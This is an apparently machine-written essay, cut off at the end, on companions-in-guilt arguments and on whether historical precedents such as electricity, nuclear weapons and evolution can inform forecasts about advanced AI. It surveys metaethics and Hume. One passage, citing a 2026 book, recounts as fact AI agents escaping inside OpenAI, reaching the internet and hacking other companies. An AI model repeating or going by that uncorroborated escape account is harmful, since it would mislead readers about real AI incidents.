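# Companions-in-guilt arguments and the rejection of precedents for AI

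## Induction, analogy and the disputed precedents for AI

A companions-in-guilt argument answers a skeptic about one kind of belief by arguing that the skeptic's reason for doubt would count just as heavily against another kind, which the skeptic relies on and won't give up. Philosophers have used the argument mostly to defend morality. Hardly anyone has applied it by name to artificial intelligence, although it clearly bears on a dispute about precedents for AI. People who want to know what advanced AI will do often point to precedents such as the spread of electricity or the building of the first nuclear weapons. Others reply that AI is unlike anything before it, so nothing follows from the old cases. But every new thing differs from its predecessors in some way, and people reason from old cases to new ones all the time, so the reply might also rule out inferences that the people who make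 it rely on.

### Reasoning from past cases

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, where the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A commuter whose Monday train has been late all year expects it to be late next Monday. An argument from analogy infers that two things alike in some respects are probably alike in a further one. A homeowner has reason to check her cellar for damp if the house next door has a damp cellar and is the same age and by the same builder as hers. Any difference between the houses is a disanalogy, but it matters only if it is relevant to damp. Her house may stand higher up the hill, which is relevant, while the colour of its door is not.

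Some inductions use numbers. A couple planning an outdoor wedding for the second Saturday in June might check whether it rained on that Saturday in each of the past thirty years. Those thirty days are their reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. If it rained on nine of them, the base rate of rain, or its frequency within the class, is 30%. But suppose this spring has been unusually warm, and it rained on five of the ten Saturdays that followed the warmest springs. If the couple use only those ten days as their reference class, the base rate is 50%. Both counts are correct, and the couple can't tell from the weather records alone which class to use.

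The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and again in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), why observed cases should be any guide to unobserved ones. Bread nourished people yesterday, but it doesn't follow that it will nourish them tomorrow unless the future resembles the past in the relevant way. Hume saw only two possible sources of support for that assumption, logic and experience. Logic alone cannot support it, because a world where bread turns poisonous overnight involves no contradiction. The argument from experience is that the future has always turned out much like the past so far, so presumably it will again. But that argument is itself an induction from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it supports induction only for somebody who already trusts induction.

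The circularity is worse than it looks, because a bad rule can justify itself in the same way. A gambler might always bet that whatever has happened so far will stop happening. If he keeps losing, he can use the same rule to conclude that his method will start to work, because it has always failed so far.

Hume's argument seems to lead to inductive skepticism, the view that no observed case gives any reason to believe anything about unobserved cases. This is much stronger than the undisputed claim that inductions sometimes go wrong. It implies that ten thousand nourishing loaves of bread give no reason to expect the next one to nourish. Hume continued to eat bread and attributed the expectation that it would nourish him to habit. Philosophers have since proposed many solutions, but none has won general agreement.

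### The precedents

In the AI debate, a precedent is a past case or class of cases that someone cites as evidence about how advanced AI will develop or behave. Most of the disagreement is about five kinds of precedent.

People who expect AI to change the world slowly favor general-purpose technologies, which have uses across a whole economy, as precedents. Factory owners, for example, had electric motors for decades before most of them rearranged their plants to take advantage of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) predict in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI far beyond human ability would kill everyone. According to a review on the security and law site Lawfare, they also use precedents, but to show that such AI is possible. They cite airplanes, rockets and nuclear weapons, which once seemed out of reach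 although physics permitted them.

Nuclear weapons also show that a technology can be as dangerous as people fear. Malo Bourgon of MIRI agreed in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (available on openparliament.ca) that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong. But he said some were right, as with nuclear weapons, which turned out to be real and catastrophic and which governments treat very differently from the internet.

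People who worry about AI usually cite human evolution as the precedent for a mind that ends up with the wrong goals. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, but the humans it produced want sweet food and sex, and use contraception. By analogy, developers who train an AI hard toward one result may get a system that pursues something else.

Some writers draw a related analogy between training an AI and raising an animal. A chimpanzee that people have raised lovingly at home can still attack them as an adult, so an AI's good behavior during training may not last. Other writers use the extinction of animal species as a reference class for human extinction.

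Some skeptics compare AI risk to failed predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, all of which people expected to destroy civilization, and adds AI as the latest case. The article concedes that the reasoning behind each prediction deserves separate evaluation. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron concludes more firmly that catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate the harm and underestimate how well people adapt. Of his examples, only the 1960s panic about automation and mass unemployment directly supports this conclusion. Others are better evidence that clever people underrate new machines: Ken Olsen saw no reason in 1977 for anyone to have a computer at home, and Paul Krugman expected the internet to matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.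 A record of failed extinction predictions is also limited as evidence because no one would survive to record a correct one.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) combined and interpreted reference classes in different ways to get a starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For a milder outcome, AI control over the resources that humans now control, they ranged from 5% to 60%. Freitas Groff concludes that there is a non-speculative case for concern, although most of the classes don't support better-than-even odds of doom. One could also conclude that the estimates depend mostly on the choice of class.

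### Who rejects what

Few people reject all of these precedents. Yudkowsky and Soares reject technological base rates. They take little comfort from humanity's survival of every technology so far, because with earlier technologies people could fail, learn from the failure and try again. With superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at everything, they think the first serious failure would be the last. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject that both men co-wrote, accordingly predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe".

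Some more optimistic writers reject the biological comparisons instead. Matthew Barnett complains that people choose animal analogies for the picture they evoke, while Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose deny that evolution resembles AI training closely enough to support the warning.

The broadest rejection is of using precedents to estimate probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to yield a probability that governments could act on, though they accepted that history offers qualitative lessons.

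Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison with evolution that Pope and Belrose reject. A critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the forum LessWrong, *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, accepts the comparison as an aid to intuition. The reviewer objects that it would be a decisive argument only if the book dealt with the disanalogies between evolution and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), which it mostly doesn't.

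### "AI as Normal Technology" and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor denied that precedents can yield a probability of catastrophe, but they later wrote the best-known argument from precedent in the debate, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They oppose the tendency to treat AI as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that cars and social media had social effects nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and that they expect the same of AI.

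The argument depends on the gap between inventing a method and getting it into use. Benefits and harms come mainly from use, which lags far behind invention in high-stakes settings. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which organizations predict what individuals will do, such as criminal risk scoring and insurance. Most still ran on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They give safety as a major reason for the lag. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Their other main example is driving. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learned through a similar loop, but it took over two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe enough to attempt.

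The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", replied in mid-2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Part of the reply accepts past adoption as a guide but disputes the choice of examples. The group argues that hospitals and courts are the most cautious buyers, and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. While hospitals were deliberating over sepsis software, doctors started using ChatGPT, and one study found 76% of them using it for clinical decisions. Another found that adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay had already tried to address this kind of evidence. It noted that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of its mass-market release, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years, but that this use took up only 0.5%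 to 3.5% of working hours. The two sides were therefore partly measuring different things, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts fully as a user but adds very little to the share of hours.

The group objects mainly to the analogy with older technologies. It expects AI to speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up research further, until estimates based on how those technologies spread no longer apply. AI companies face few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that AI research already relies heavily on AI and that automation would probably increase gradually. The reply agrees that the increase would be gradual but points out that a smooth curve can still be very steep. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so the feedback is a matter of degree. The two sides disagree about how large the difference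 in degree will be, which can't be determined from the history of electricity.

The AI Futures Project also accuses its opponents of inconsistency. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, a speculative risk, and say it has no useful reference class. They class nuclear war as non-speculative. Yet the world has seen one nuclear conflict in 80 years, and forecasters disagree widely about the chance of another. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were at or below 16% and another quarter were at or above 40%. Separately, two teams of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. There is also no precise model of how AI might erode social trust, a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously. The charge of inconsistency seems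 fair, at least against anyone who treats the lack of a reference class as a reason to set a risk aside.

The AI Futures Project's favorite precedent is COVID-19. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, "growthers", who extrapolated the rising case numbers, and "base-raters", who reasoned that the world seldom changes that fast. The growthers were right, but this is only weak evidence against using base rates, because epidemics had spread around the world before. Someone who asked how often fast-growing outbreaks become pandemics would also have been using a base rate, and a more alarming one. The project anticipates this objection and answers that few people saw things that way at the time. It also admits that it picked an alarm that came true over ones that didn't, such as the panic over Halley's comet in 1910. It says it asks only that people use their best judgment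 under uncertainty and not treat a lack of certainty as proof of safety.

Another LessWrong essay, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection has some force, since the effects of a new kind of technology can also arrive gradually.

### Where things stood in late 2026

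In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026). They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They chart the debate on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Technological determinists, among whom they count many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, see the potential and neglect the bottlenecks. People who want technology to fit existing institutions do the opposite. The three authors want more work that takes both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

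The claim about bottlenecks still relies on the older precedents, though more loosely. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues go beyond this argument from history by asking whether testing could also become faster. If reform can ease a bottleneck, past delays are a less certain guide to future ones. They also propose to measure directly how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

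Those worried about AI can also cite newer cases. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. This precedent comes from AI itself, but extending it to a superintelligence still requires an inference.

### Both sides choose

Everyone in this dispute relies on precedents, including the people who call AI unprecedented. Bensinger and colleagues predict a catastrophe with no parallel, but they argue for one of its preconditions from the historical pattern that once people automate a computational task, machines usually end up doing it far better than humans. Their main example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the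 strongest. The AI Futures Project calls AI profoundly abnormal, but it supports its belief in superhuman AI skill by citing the many human geniuses whom later geniuses surpassed.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers a wider sample. It uses language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and impacts from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, argued that throughout history countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, replied in effect that this record covers only risks that people can recover from. His own case that nobody can control superintelligence forever depends on another record, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely, though he didn't state this premise and the models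 inferred it from the rest of what he said. On jobs, 17 optimists appealed to history, arguing that automating routine tasks moves people up to better work. Pessimists answered that AI breaks this pattern because it extends to thinking itself. The guests on one podcast don't represent the whole debate, but both camps seem to argue from precedent.

Sometimes each side just lists the precedents that favour it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimized and ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) responds with Malthus on overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The reviewer concedes that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

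Choosing among precedents is sometimes unavoidable, so whether the choice is sound depends on the reason for it. The objection that "there will be no second try" concerns one feature of one risk, and it leaves most of history usable. The objection that "AI is different from everything before it" is much broader, because every new case differs from earlier ones in some way. Even tomorrow's bread differs from all earlier bread in that nobody has eaten it yet. If any such difference were enough to reject a precedent, we could not use induction at all.

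## How a companions-in-guilt argument works

The remark about tomorrow's bread is a companions-in-guilt argument in miniature. Philosophers have studied such arguments mostly in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. The general form is:

1. If the skeptical argument succeeds against its target, it also succeeds against the companion.
2. The companion is in good standing, so the skeptical argument does not succeed against it.
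3. Therefore, the skeptical argument does not succeed against its target.

The target is whatever the skeptic doubts. The companion is another domain that people trust but to which the same doubt would apply. In *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, Cowie (2014) uses the term "parity premise" for the claim that the doubt applies to both domains. He states the argument in much this way for morality, although he thinks it can't succeed there.

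Cowie and Rowland give a deliberately simple example in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the subject. Suppose somebody argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree about morality so widely and stubbornly. People also disagree stubbornly about the age of the earth. The best estimates put it at about 4.5 billion years, and young-earth creationists put it at about 6,000. But nobody on either side concludes that the earth has no particular age. So stubborn disagreement isn't enough to show that a subject has no facts, and the argument against moral facts fails as it stands. The skeptic could still try a narrower argument, perhaps about disagreement among people who accept all the same evidence. The age of the earth might not be a companion for that argument, so the parity premise needs checking again each time the skeptic's reason changes.

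Cowie's survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* (2018) offers two tests for any argument of this kind. The test of companionship is whether the companion has the feature that made the skeptic doubt the target. The test of costliness is how implausible or damaging it would be to give the companion up. Costliness comes in degrees. A doubt that would also rule out all knowledge of the external world is harder to accept than one that would also rule out only, say, facts about which paintings are good.

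### From Mackie to Cuneo

The strategy is much older than its name. In a work that Cowie and Rowland cite from a 1738 edition, the English philosopher Samuel Clarke considered a man who denies that he ought to save an innocent person's life when he easily could. Clarke compared him to someone who understands geometry but denies that a square is double a triangle with the same base and height.

The name comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie was an error theorist about morality. He thought that moral judgments are attempts to state facts, but that no such facts exist. He argued that moral facts would be too strange to exist, partly because they would give people categorical reasons, which are reasons to act regardless of what they want. He wrote that the best reply for his opponents was "not to evade this issue, but to look for companions in guilt".

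In the 1980s and 1990s, many defenders of moral realism used colour as the companion. John McDowell pointed out that colours depend on how people see, yet a rose doesn't turn blue because someone thinks it is blue. Values might likewise depend on human responses and still leave room for people to be wrong about them. The comparison fails the companionship test, at least against Mackie's objection to categorical reasons, because a rose's redness doesn't give anyone a categorical reason to act.

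Judgments about belief look more promising. If a father finds the missing money in his son's drawer, he has a reason to believe that his son took it, however much he wants not to. So there seem to be epistemic facts, meaning facts about which beliefs are reasonable or justified, and they seem to apply to people regardless of their wishes. Terence Cuneo built *The Normative Web* (2007) on this parallel. James Lenman's review, *The Normative Web* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out the book's core argument, which runs roughly as follows:

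1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

Cuneo supports premise 1 by going through six features that critics find objectionable in moral facts. Moral facts depend on ordinary facts in a way that nobody has explained. They supposedly motivate people by themselves. They give categorical reasons, they don't fit easily into a scientific picture of the world, they explain little, and people keep arguing about them. Cuneo answers that epistemic facts have all six features too. For example, ordinary facts about the evidence make a verdict reasonable or unreasonable, but explaining how fingerprints make a verdict reasonable is no easier than explaining how a punch comes to be wrong.

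The parallel is hardest to maintain for motivation and disagreement. People don't choose their beliefs the way they choose their actions, so it is odd to say that reasons for belief motivate. Cuneo replies that moral reasons can bear on what to believe and epistemic reasons on what to intend. On disagreement, he argues that moral disputes also involve disputes about human nature and religion, so they aren't confined to morality. Fletcher (2009), in *Uneasy Companions*, doubts that the parallel holds for disagreement. Cultures differ over what they count as evidence, but he finds it hard even to imagine a coherent set of standards for belief that is fundamentally unlike ours, while coherent and very different moral codes are easy to find. If Fletcher is right, a skeptic who argues from disagreement can resist premise 1.

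A more serious threat to premise 1 is that reasons for belief may be nothing more than evidence. Lenman suggests that smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire just because it makes a fire more likely. In symbols, A is a reason to believe B, given background evidence e, when P(B | A and e) is greater than P(B | e). If smoke raises the chance of a fire in the valley from 1% to 60%, that is a fact about smoke and fires, and it includes no claim about what anyone should believe.

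Lenman illustrates the point with a book of accurate facts about catching fish. Highly intelligent cows would admire the research but have no use for it, while intelligent seals would treat the same facts as excellent advice. Evidence may be like this, except that everybody has a use for it, as the seals do for the book, because everybody has an interest in getting things right. On that view, epistemic facts could be quite ordinary even if moral facts were as strange as Mackie thought.

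Cowie's survey takes this threat seriously but points out that "ought" may still be needed. A definition of reasonable belief must specify how likely a fire has to be before it is reasonable to believe in one. The obvious answer, "likely enough that one may believe in it", uses the kind of term the definition was meant to avoid. This difficulty affects the definition more than it affects Lenman's inequality, which needs no threshold. But the survey adds that we may have to explain probability itself by how confident a reasonable person would be, which would affect the inequality as well. Premise 1 therefore depends on what probability is, which philosophers haven't settled either.

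Premise 2 concerns the consequences of denying that any belief could be irrational or justified. In the 3:16 AM interview *Normative Webs, Thomas Reid and Liturgy*, Cuneo calls the "price tag" for this denial very high. In his book, he spells out the consequences by asking whether we have any reason to believe epistemic nihilism, the view that there are no epistemic facts. Nihilists who say yes contradict themselves. If they say no, then according to Cuneo, nobody makes a rational mistake by rejecting nihilism, no belief is better or worse founded than any other (so astrology is on a level with astronomy), and there can be no arguments for anything, including nihilism.

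Fletcher replies on the nihilist's behalf that the last of these consequences follows only if evidence for a claim is the same as a reason to believe it. A nihilist can present evidence that nihilism is true while denying that this gives anyone a reason to believe it. That position is odd but apparently consistent, and it lets the nihilist avoid the most alarming of the consequences Cuneo lists.

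Even if both premises hold up, steps 3 to 5 go beyond the general form, which concludes only that a particular argument against the target fails. Cuneo concludes that moral facts exist, and then that realism about them is true. But his six parallels show at most that six familiar complaints against morality also apply to belief. Someone might reject moral facts on another ground that has no bearing on belief. Richard Joyce, himself an error theorist, objects that people who make companions-in-guilt arguments confuse error theory with one argument for it. Luke Elson, reviewing the collection that contains Joyce's paper for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, answers that nearly every error theorist relies mainly on some version of Mackie's complaint about strangeness, so their case would be much weaker without it. That seems right, but weakening the case against moral facts does not prove that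 they exist.

### Analogy, entailment and absorption

In *Companions in guilt*, Lillehammer distinguishes arguments that connect a target to its companion by analogy, by entailment or by absorption.

Someone who argues by analogy claims that the target and the companion share the troubling feature. Renford Bambrough's *Moral Scepticism and Moral Knowledge* (1979) contains many such arguments. Some people distrust ethics because moral reasoning eventually runs out of reasons. Bambrough replies that this happens in every inquiry, including logic, since any attempt to justify the basic rules of logic has to use them. He says the moral skeptic is "partial and selective" in applying an argument of indefinitely wide scope. The description fits selective skepticism, which means doubting one domain or kind of inference while still trusting others.

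Shared features are easy to find, however, because everything resembles everything else in some way. Lillehammer illustrates this with "girds", imaginary silvery birds that have gills and weigh about 500 grams. Someone who doubts that girds exist won't be persuaded by hearing that some vegetables also weigh 500 grams or that many fish are silvery, because neither weight nor colour was the reason for doubt. Pointing out that fish have gills is more relevant, since the gills made girds hard to believe in, but fish live in water, where gills work, and girds live in the air. To succeed, an argument by analogy has to find a shared feature that caused the doubt and is as much of a problem for the companion as for the target.

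Arguments by entailment try to show that the companion is legitimate only if the target is too. Hilary Putnam argued that scientific inquiry depends on value judgments, so anyone who denies that values can be objective also undermines science. This argument requires only that science depend on values, not that science and ethics resemble each other. In an encyclopedia entry, *Companions in Guilt Strategy*, Lillehammer notes that such dependence is hard to prove and may be limited. The objective values that science needs might include a preference for simple theories but not a right to privacy. Philosophers sometimes classify the same argument differently. Fletcher treats Cuneo's as an argument by entailment, while Lillehammer finds both entailment and analogy in it.

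Absorption is more ambitious because it treats the target as part of the companion. Russ Shafer-Landau argued in 2006 that ethics is a branch of philosophy and that a branch inherits the essential traits of the whole. Philosophical questions, such as whether the mind is identical to the body, have objectively true answers even though philosophers never agree on them. He concluded that ethical questions have objectively true answers too. Lillehammer objects that belonging to a respectable category guarantees very little. Isaac Newton practised both physics and alchemy, and classing both as science would not make his alchemy more credible or his physics less so.

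That objection also applies to arguments about AI precedents. Not all inductions are good, so the good standing of induction in general doesn't establish that predicting AI from the history of electricity is sound. Arguing that it does is an argument by absorption, and it fails for the same reason as Shafer-Landau's. An argument by analogy would have a better chance. Someone making it would take the particular reason given for rejecting electricity as a precedent and look for that same reason in inductions that everyone accepts.

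### Accepting the cost

Companions-in-guilt arguments appeal to philosophers partly because they don't require finding the flaw in the skeptic's reasoning. Zeno of Elea argued that nothing can move. As Zhou and Borchert note in *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023), someone hearing his arguments for the first time can reasonably conclude that they fail without knowing where. But even a successful companions-in-guilt argument shows only that the skeptic has relied on at least one false premise or on faulty reasoning, without identifying the mistake.

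A companions-in-guilt argument also provides no positive account of its target. If doubts about moral knowledge would equally rule out mathematical knowledge, those doubts are probably mistaken, but we still don't know how anyone comes to know that cruelty is wrong. Similarly, "AI is different" might be a bad reason to ignore the history of electricity, but electricity might still be a poor guide to AI.

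The most awkward limit is that a skeptic can run the argument backwards. Both sides can accept the parity premise, "if the skeptical argument succeeds against the target, it succeeds against the companion". The defender reasons by modus tollens that since the skeptical argument fails against the companion, it also fails against the target. The skeptic reasons by modus ponens that since it succeeds against the target, it also succeeds against the companion. Both inferences are valid, so the dispute depends on whether we should be more confident in the companion or in the skeptical argument.

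Bart Streumer defends the skeptical position in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), arguing that all normative judgments are mistaken, including judgments about what there is reason to believe. He accepts that there is therefore no reason to believe his own theory, and he also argues that nobody can believe it. Anyone who understands the theory knows it implies that there is no reason to believe it, and in his view people can't believe something while thinking that they have no reason to. He uses this to explain why that implication seems so intolerable. If we can't believe the theory, we should expect to be certain that it is false even if it is true.

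Zhou and Borchert agree that the theory doesn't refute itself, since a theory can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it. But they deny that it is unbelievable in the ordinary sense. A student whose professor convinces her that none of her beliefs has any foundation will still believe most of them when she leaves the room. If people can believe the theory, their confidence that it is false counts against it again. Zhou and Borchert think it is more reasonable to suspect a mistake somewhere in a long and controversial argument than to accept that a person looking at her hands has no reason to believe she has hands.

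In his 2014 book, Jonas Olson denies that there are irreducibly normative reasons of any kind, for belief or for action, but he still accepts that there is evidence. On his view, a detective can have decisive evidence that the gardener is guilty, and what we call her reasons for believing it come from her aims or from the standards of her job. Cowie's survey counts Olson among those who give up categorical reasons for belief, while Zhou and Borchert count him among those who deny parity. Both descriptions fit the 2014 position, because Olson gives up these reasons and then argues that we lose little by it. In 2018 he rejected parity explicitly. He argued that the function of beliefs is to help people find their way around the world by carrying mostly correct information, and that the standards for belief come from that function. Zhou and Borchert reply that morality may also have a function,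 such as helping people live together. If a function can support standards for belief, it could support moral standards too, and an error theory about morality would be unnecessary.

*No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025), titled in reply to Zhou and Borchert's paper, defends a way out of the parity argument against recent objections. It concludes that the objections will do little to persuade people who already disbelieve in categorical normativity. This is a fair point about persuasion, because categorical reasons are a philosopher's notion and someone who never believed in them loses nothing by rejecting them.

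Induction would be much harder to give up. A skeptic about AI precedents who gave it up, as Hume nearly did, would have to say that the history of electricity is no evidence about AI, and that bread nourishing us yesterday is no evidence that it will tomorrow. No one in the AI dispute says anything like this.

### What the argument is not

Tu quoque, Latin for "you too", is a reply that turns a criticism back on the critic. A patient whose doctor tells him to stop smoking might answer that the doctor smokes, but that has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer. A companions-in-guilt argument can sound similar because it often begins with something the skeptic relies on. But its second premise is that the companion is in good standing, not just that the skeptic believes in it. For the same reason, Lillehammer excludes comparisons with claims just as doubtful as the target. For example,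 defending ethics by comparing it to a religion that presupposes an all-powerful lawgiver would not reassure anyone who doubted both.

In the AI dispute, a critic might tell Yudkowsky and Soares that they shouldn't reject the record of past technologies when they rely so heavily on human evolution. If the critic stops there, the argument is a tu quoque, because neither past technologies nor human evolution may be a good guide to AI.

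A plain charge of inconsistency is more respectable, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting views to give up. For instance, the AI Futures Project accused Narayanan and Kapoor of judging misalignment and nuclear war by different standards. Narayanan and Kapoor could have restored consistency by taking either misalignment more seriously or nuclear war less seriously. To make a companions-in-guilt argument, the AI Futures Project would have to add that worrying about nuclear war is reasonable. Few people would dispute that, and it would leave taking misalignment more seriously as the only option.

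Companions-in-guilt arguments are one form of a broader objection, that an argument proves too much. The objection applies to any argument that would establish something absurd if it worked. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God, as the greatest being anyone can conceive of, must exist, because a being that exists is greater than one that is only imagined. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Gaunilo was objecting to an argument for believing in something, whereas companions-in-guilt arguments are directed at arguments for doubt. In their case, the absurd result is always that we would have to give up something we have good reason to keep.

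## Two earlier cases: the unique universe and unobservable entities

Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) includes a companions-in-guilt argument and a reply to it. The characters disagree about whether the order in the world is evidence of a designer. Two centuries later, philosophers of science had a similar dispute about whether to believe in things too small to see. In each dispute, one side doubted one kind of inference while trusting others, and critics replied that the same doubt would apply to the trusted inferences too.

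### Philo on the origin of worlds

In Part II of the *Dialogues*, Cleanthes compares the world to a great machine made up of smaller machines. He argues that because machines come from minds and similar effects have similar causes, something like a human mind, though far greater, made the world. Dennis Temple notes in *Hume's Logical Objection to the Argument From Design* (1992) that Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton made design arguments, and that people at the time generally ranked such arguments with the conclusions of physics.

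Philo, the skeptic, first objects that the analogy is weak. Once we know that blood circulates in some people, we can be sure that it circulates in others. If we had seen it circulate only in frogs and fish, we could still presume that it does in people, but with less confidence. Those who went on to infer that sap circulates in plants were wrong. A house is exactly the kind of thing we have seen builders make, and Philo thinks the universe is not much like a house.

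Hume then has Philo make a more sweeping objection. We can infer a builder from a house because we have often found the two together. But the universe, Philo says, is "single, individual, without parallel, or specific resemblance". To know what produces worlds, we would need experience of worlds beginning, not just of people building ships and cities. Hume had already raised the same difficulty in the *Enquiry*. If an effect were "entirely singular" and belonged to no known species, he didn't see how we could form "any conjecture or inference at all concerning its cause".

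Cleanthes replies with a companion in guilt, saying that someone could object to Copernicus in the same way by asking whether Copernicus had seen any other earths move. So if Philo's objection rules out a designer, it also rules out the motion of the earth, which Philo accepts.

Philo interrupts to say that we do have other earths. Venus and the moon turn on their axes, the planets go around the sun, and moons go around Jupiter and Saturn. Medieval philosophers had taught that heavenly bodies consist of a special substance that never changes or decays, in which case nothing on earth would be evidence about them. Galileo therefore started by showing that the moon, like the earth, is dense, has an uneven surface, and is dark where the sun doesn't light it. Astronomers could extend what they knew about one body to another only after many comparisons like these. Cleanthes has no such comparisons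 to connect building a house with producing a universe.

Philo denies the parity premise, and he didn't invent his reason to save his position, since astronomers really did have to establish the similarity before they could use it. We can call this kind of reason a stopping rule, meaning a general reason, not made up for the case, why a skeptical argument applies to its target and not to the companion.

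The *Enquiry* contains a similar exchange. The narrator argues that anyone who saw a half-finished building surrounded by bricks and tools would infer that builders had been at work and would soon finish it. Likewise, anyone who saw a single footprint on a beach would infer that a man had walked there and that the sea had washed away his other prints. He asks a friend why we can't also infer from an imperfect world that its maker will complete it later. The friend replies that we know about people from many other sources. Considered alone, a footprint shows only that something of that shape pressed into the sand. We infer a second foot because we have met plenty of people and they usually have two, but nobody has such background knowledge of makers of worlds.

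This reply is better than the objection from uniqueness. Even if the footprint were the only one that had ever appeared on that beach, the inference would still be good, because it depends on what else we know about feet.

### Swinburne's reply

In *The Argument from Design*, the philosopher Richard Swinburne (1968) tried to show that Hume had found no formal fallacy in the design argument. His version begins with the laws of nature. When people sing or dance, they produce events in a regular order. Natural laws are also regularities in the order of events, so perhaps an agent somewhat like a person is responsible for them.

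According to Swinburne, scientists often reason that if observed effects A have causes B, then similar effects A\* probably have similar causes B\*, except where the differences between A and A\* force us to say otherwise. Billiard balls bouncing in a box exert pressure on its walls. Gases also exert pressure on the walls of their containers, so physicists inferred that gases consist of particles like very small billiard balls, although they had never seen one. The same reasoning can produce weak arguments. Nineteenth-century physicists inferred from the behaviour of light that an elastic solid, the ether, fills space. But light travels so differently from ordinary waves in solids that they had to give the ether more and more peculiar properties, and the argument for it became very weak.

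Swinburne uses the gas particles to answer anyone who says that we can't infer an unobserved god without having observed other gods. He treats uniqueness as a separate objection, that we can't reach conclusions about an object that is the only one of its kind, and gives two counterexamples. Cosmologists are reaching "very well-tested scientific conclusions about the Universe as a whole". Physical anthropologists are doing the same for the origins of the human race, although it is the only human race we know of and perhaps the only one there is.

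He then argues that the objection overlooks the fact that "uniqueness is relative to description". Nothing is unique under every description. The universe and the solar system, for example, are both a number of material bodies distributed in empty space. Everything is also unique under some description. A kettle may be the only one in the world with its pattern of scratches, but its owner can still expect it to boil water.

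The kettle example is enough to refute the principle as Swinburne states it. Everything is one of a kind under some description, so if that prevented us from drawing conclusions about a thing, we could draw no conclusions about anything. This is about as good as a companions-in-guilt argument gets by the tests of companionship and costliness.

But the relativity of uniqueness gives the design argument little support either. If nothing is unique under every description, the universe will always share some description with things whose origins we understand. To tell us anything about the universe's origin, that description has to have some bearing on how such things began. The solar system formed when a cloud of gas and dust collapsed, but it doesn't follow that the universe did, although both are bodies in empty space.

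Anthropology is also a weaker companion than it looks. There is only one human race, but it is one species among millions, with fossil ancestors and living relatives. Philo could reply, as he did about the earth, that we have others to compare it with.

### How cosmologists manage with one universe

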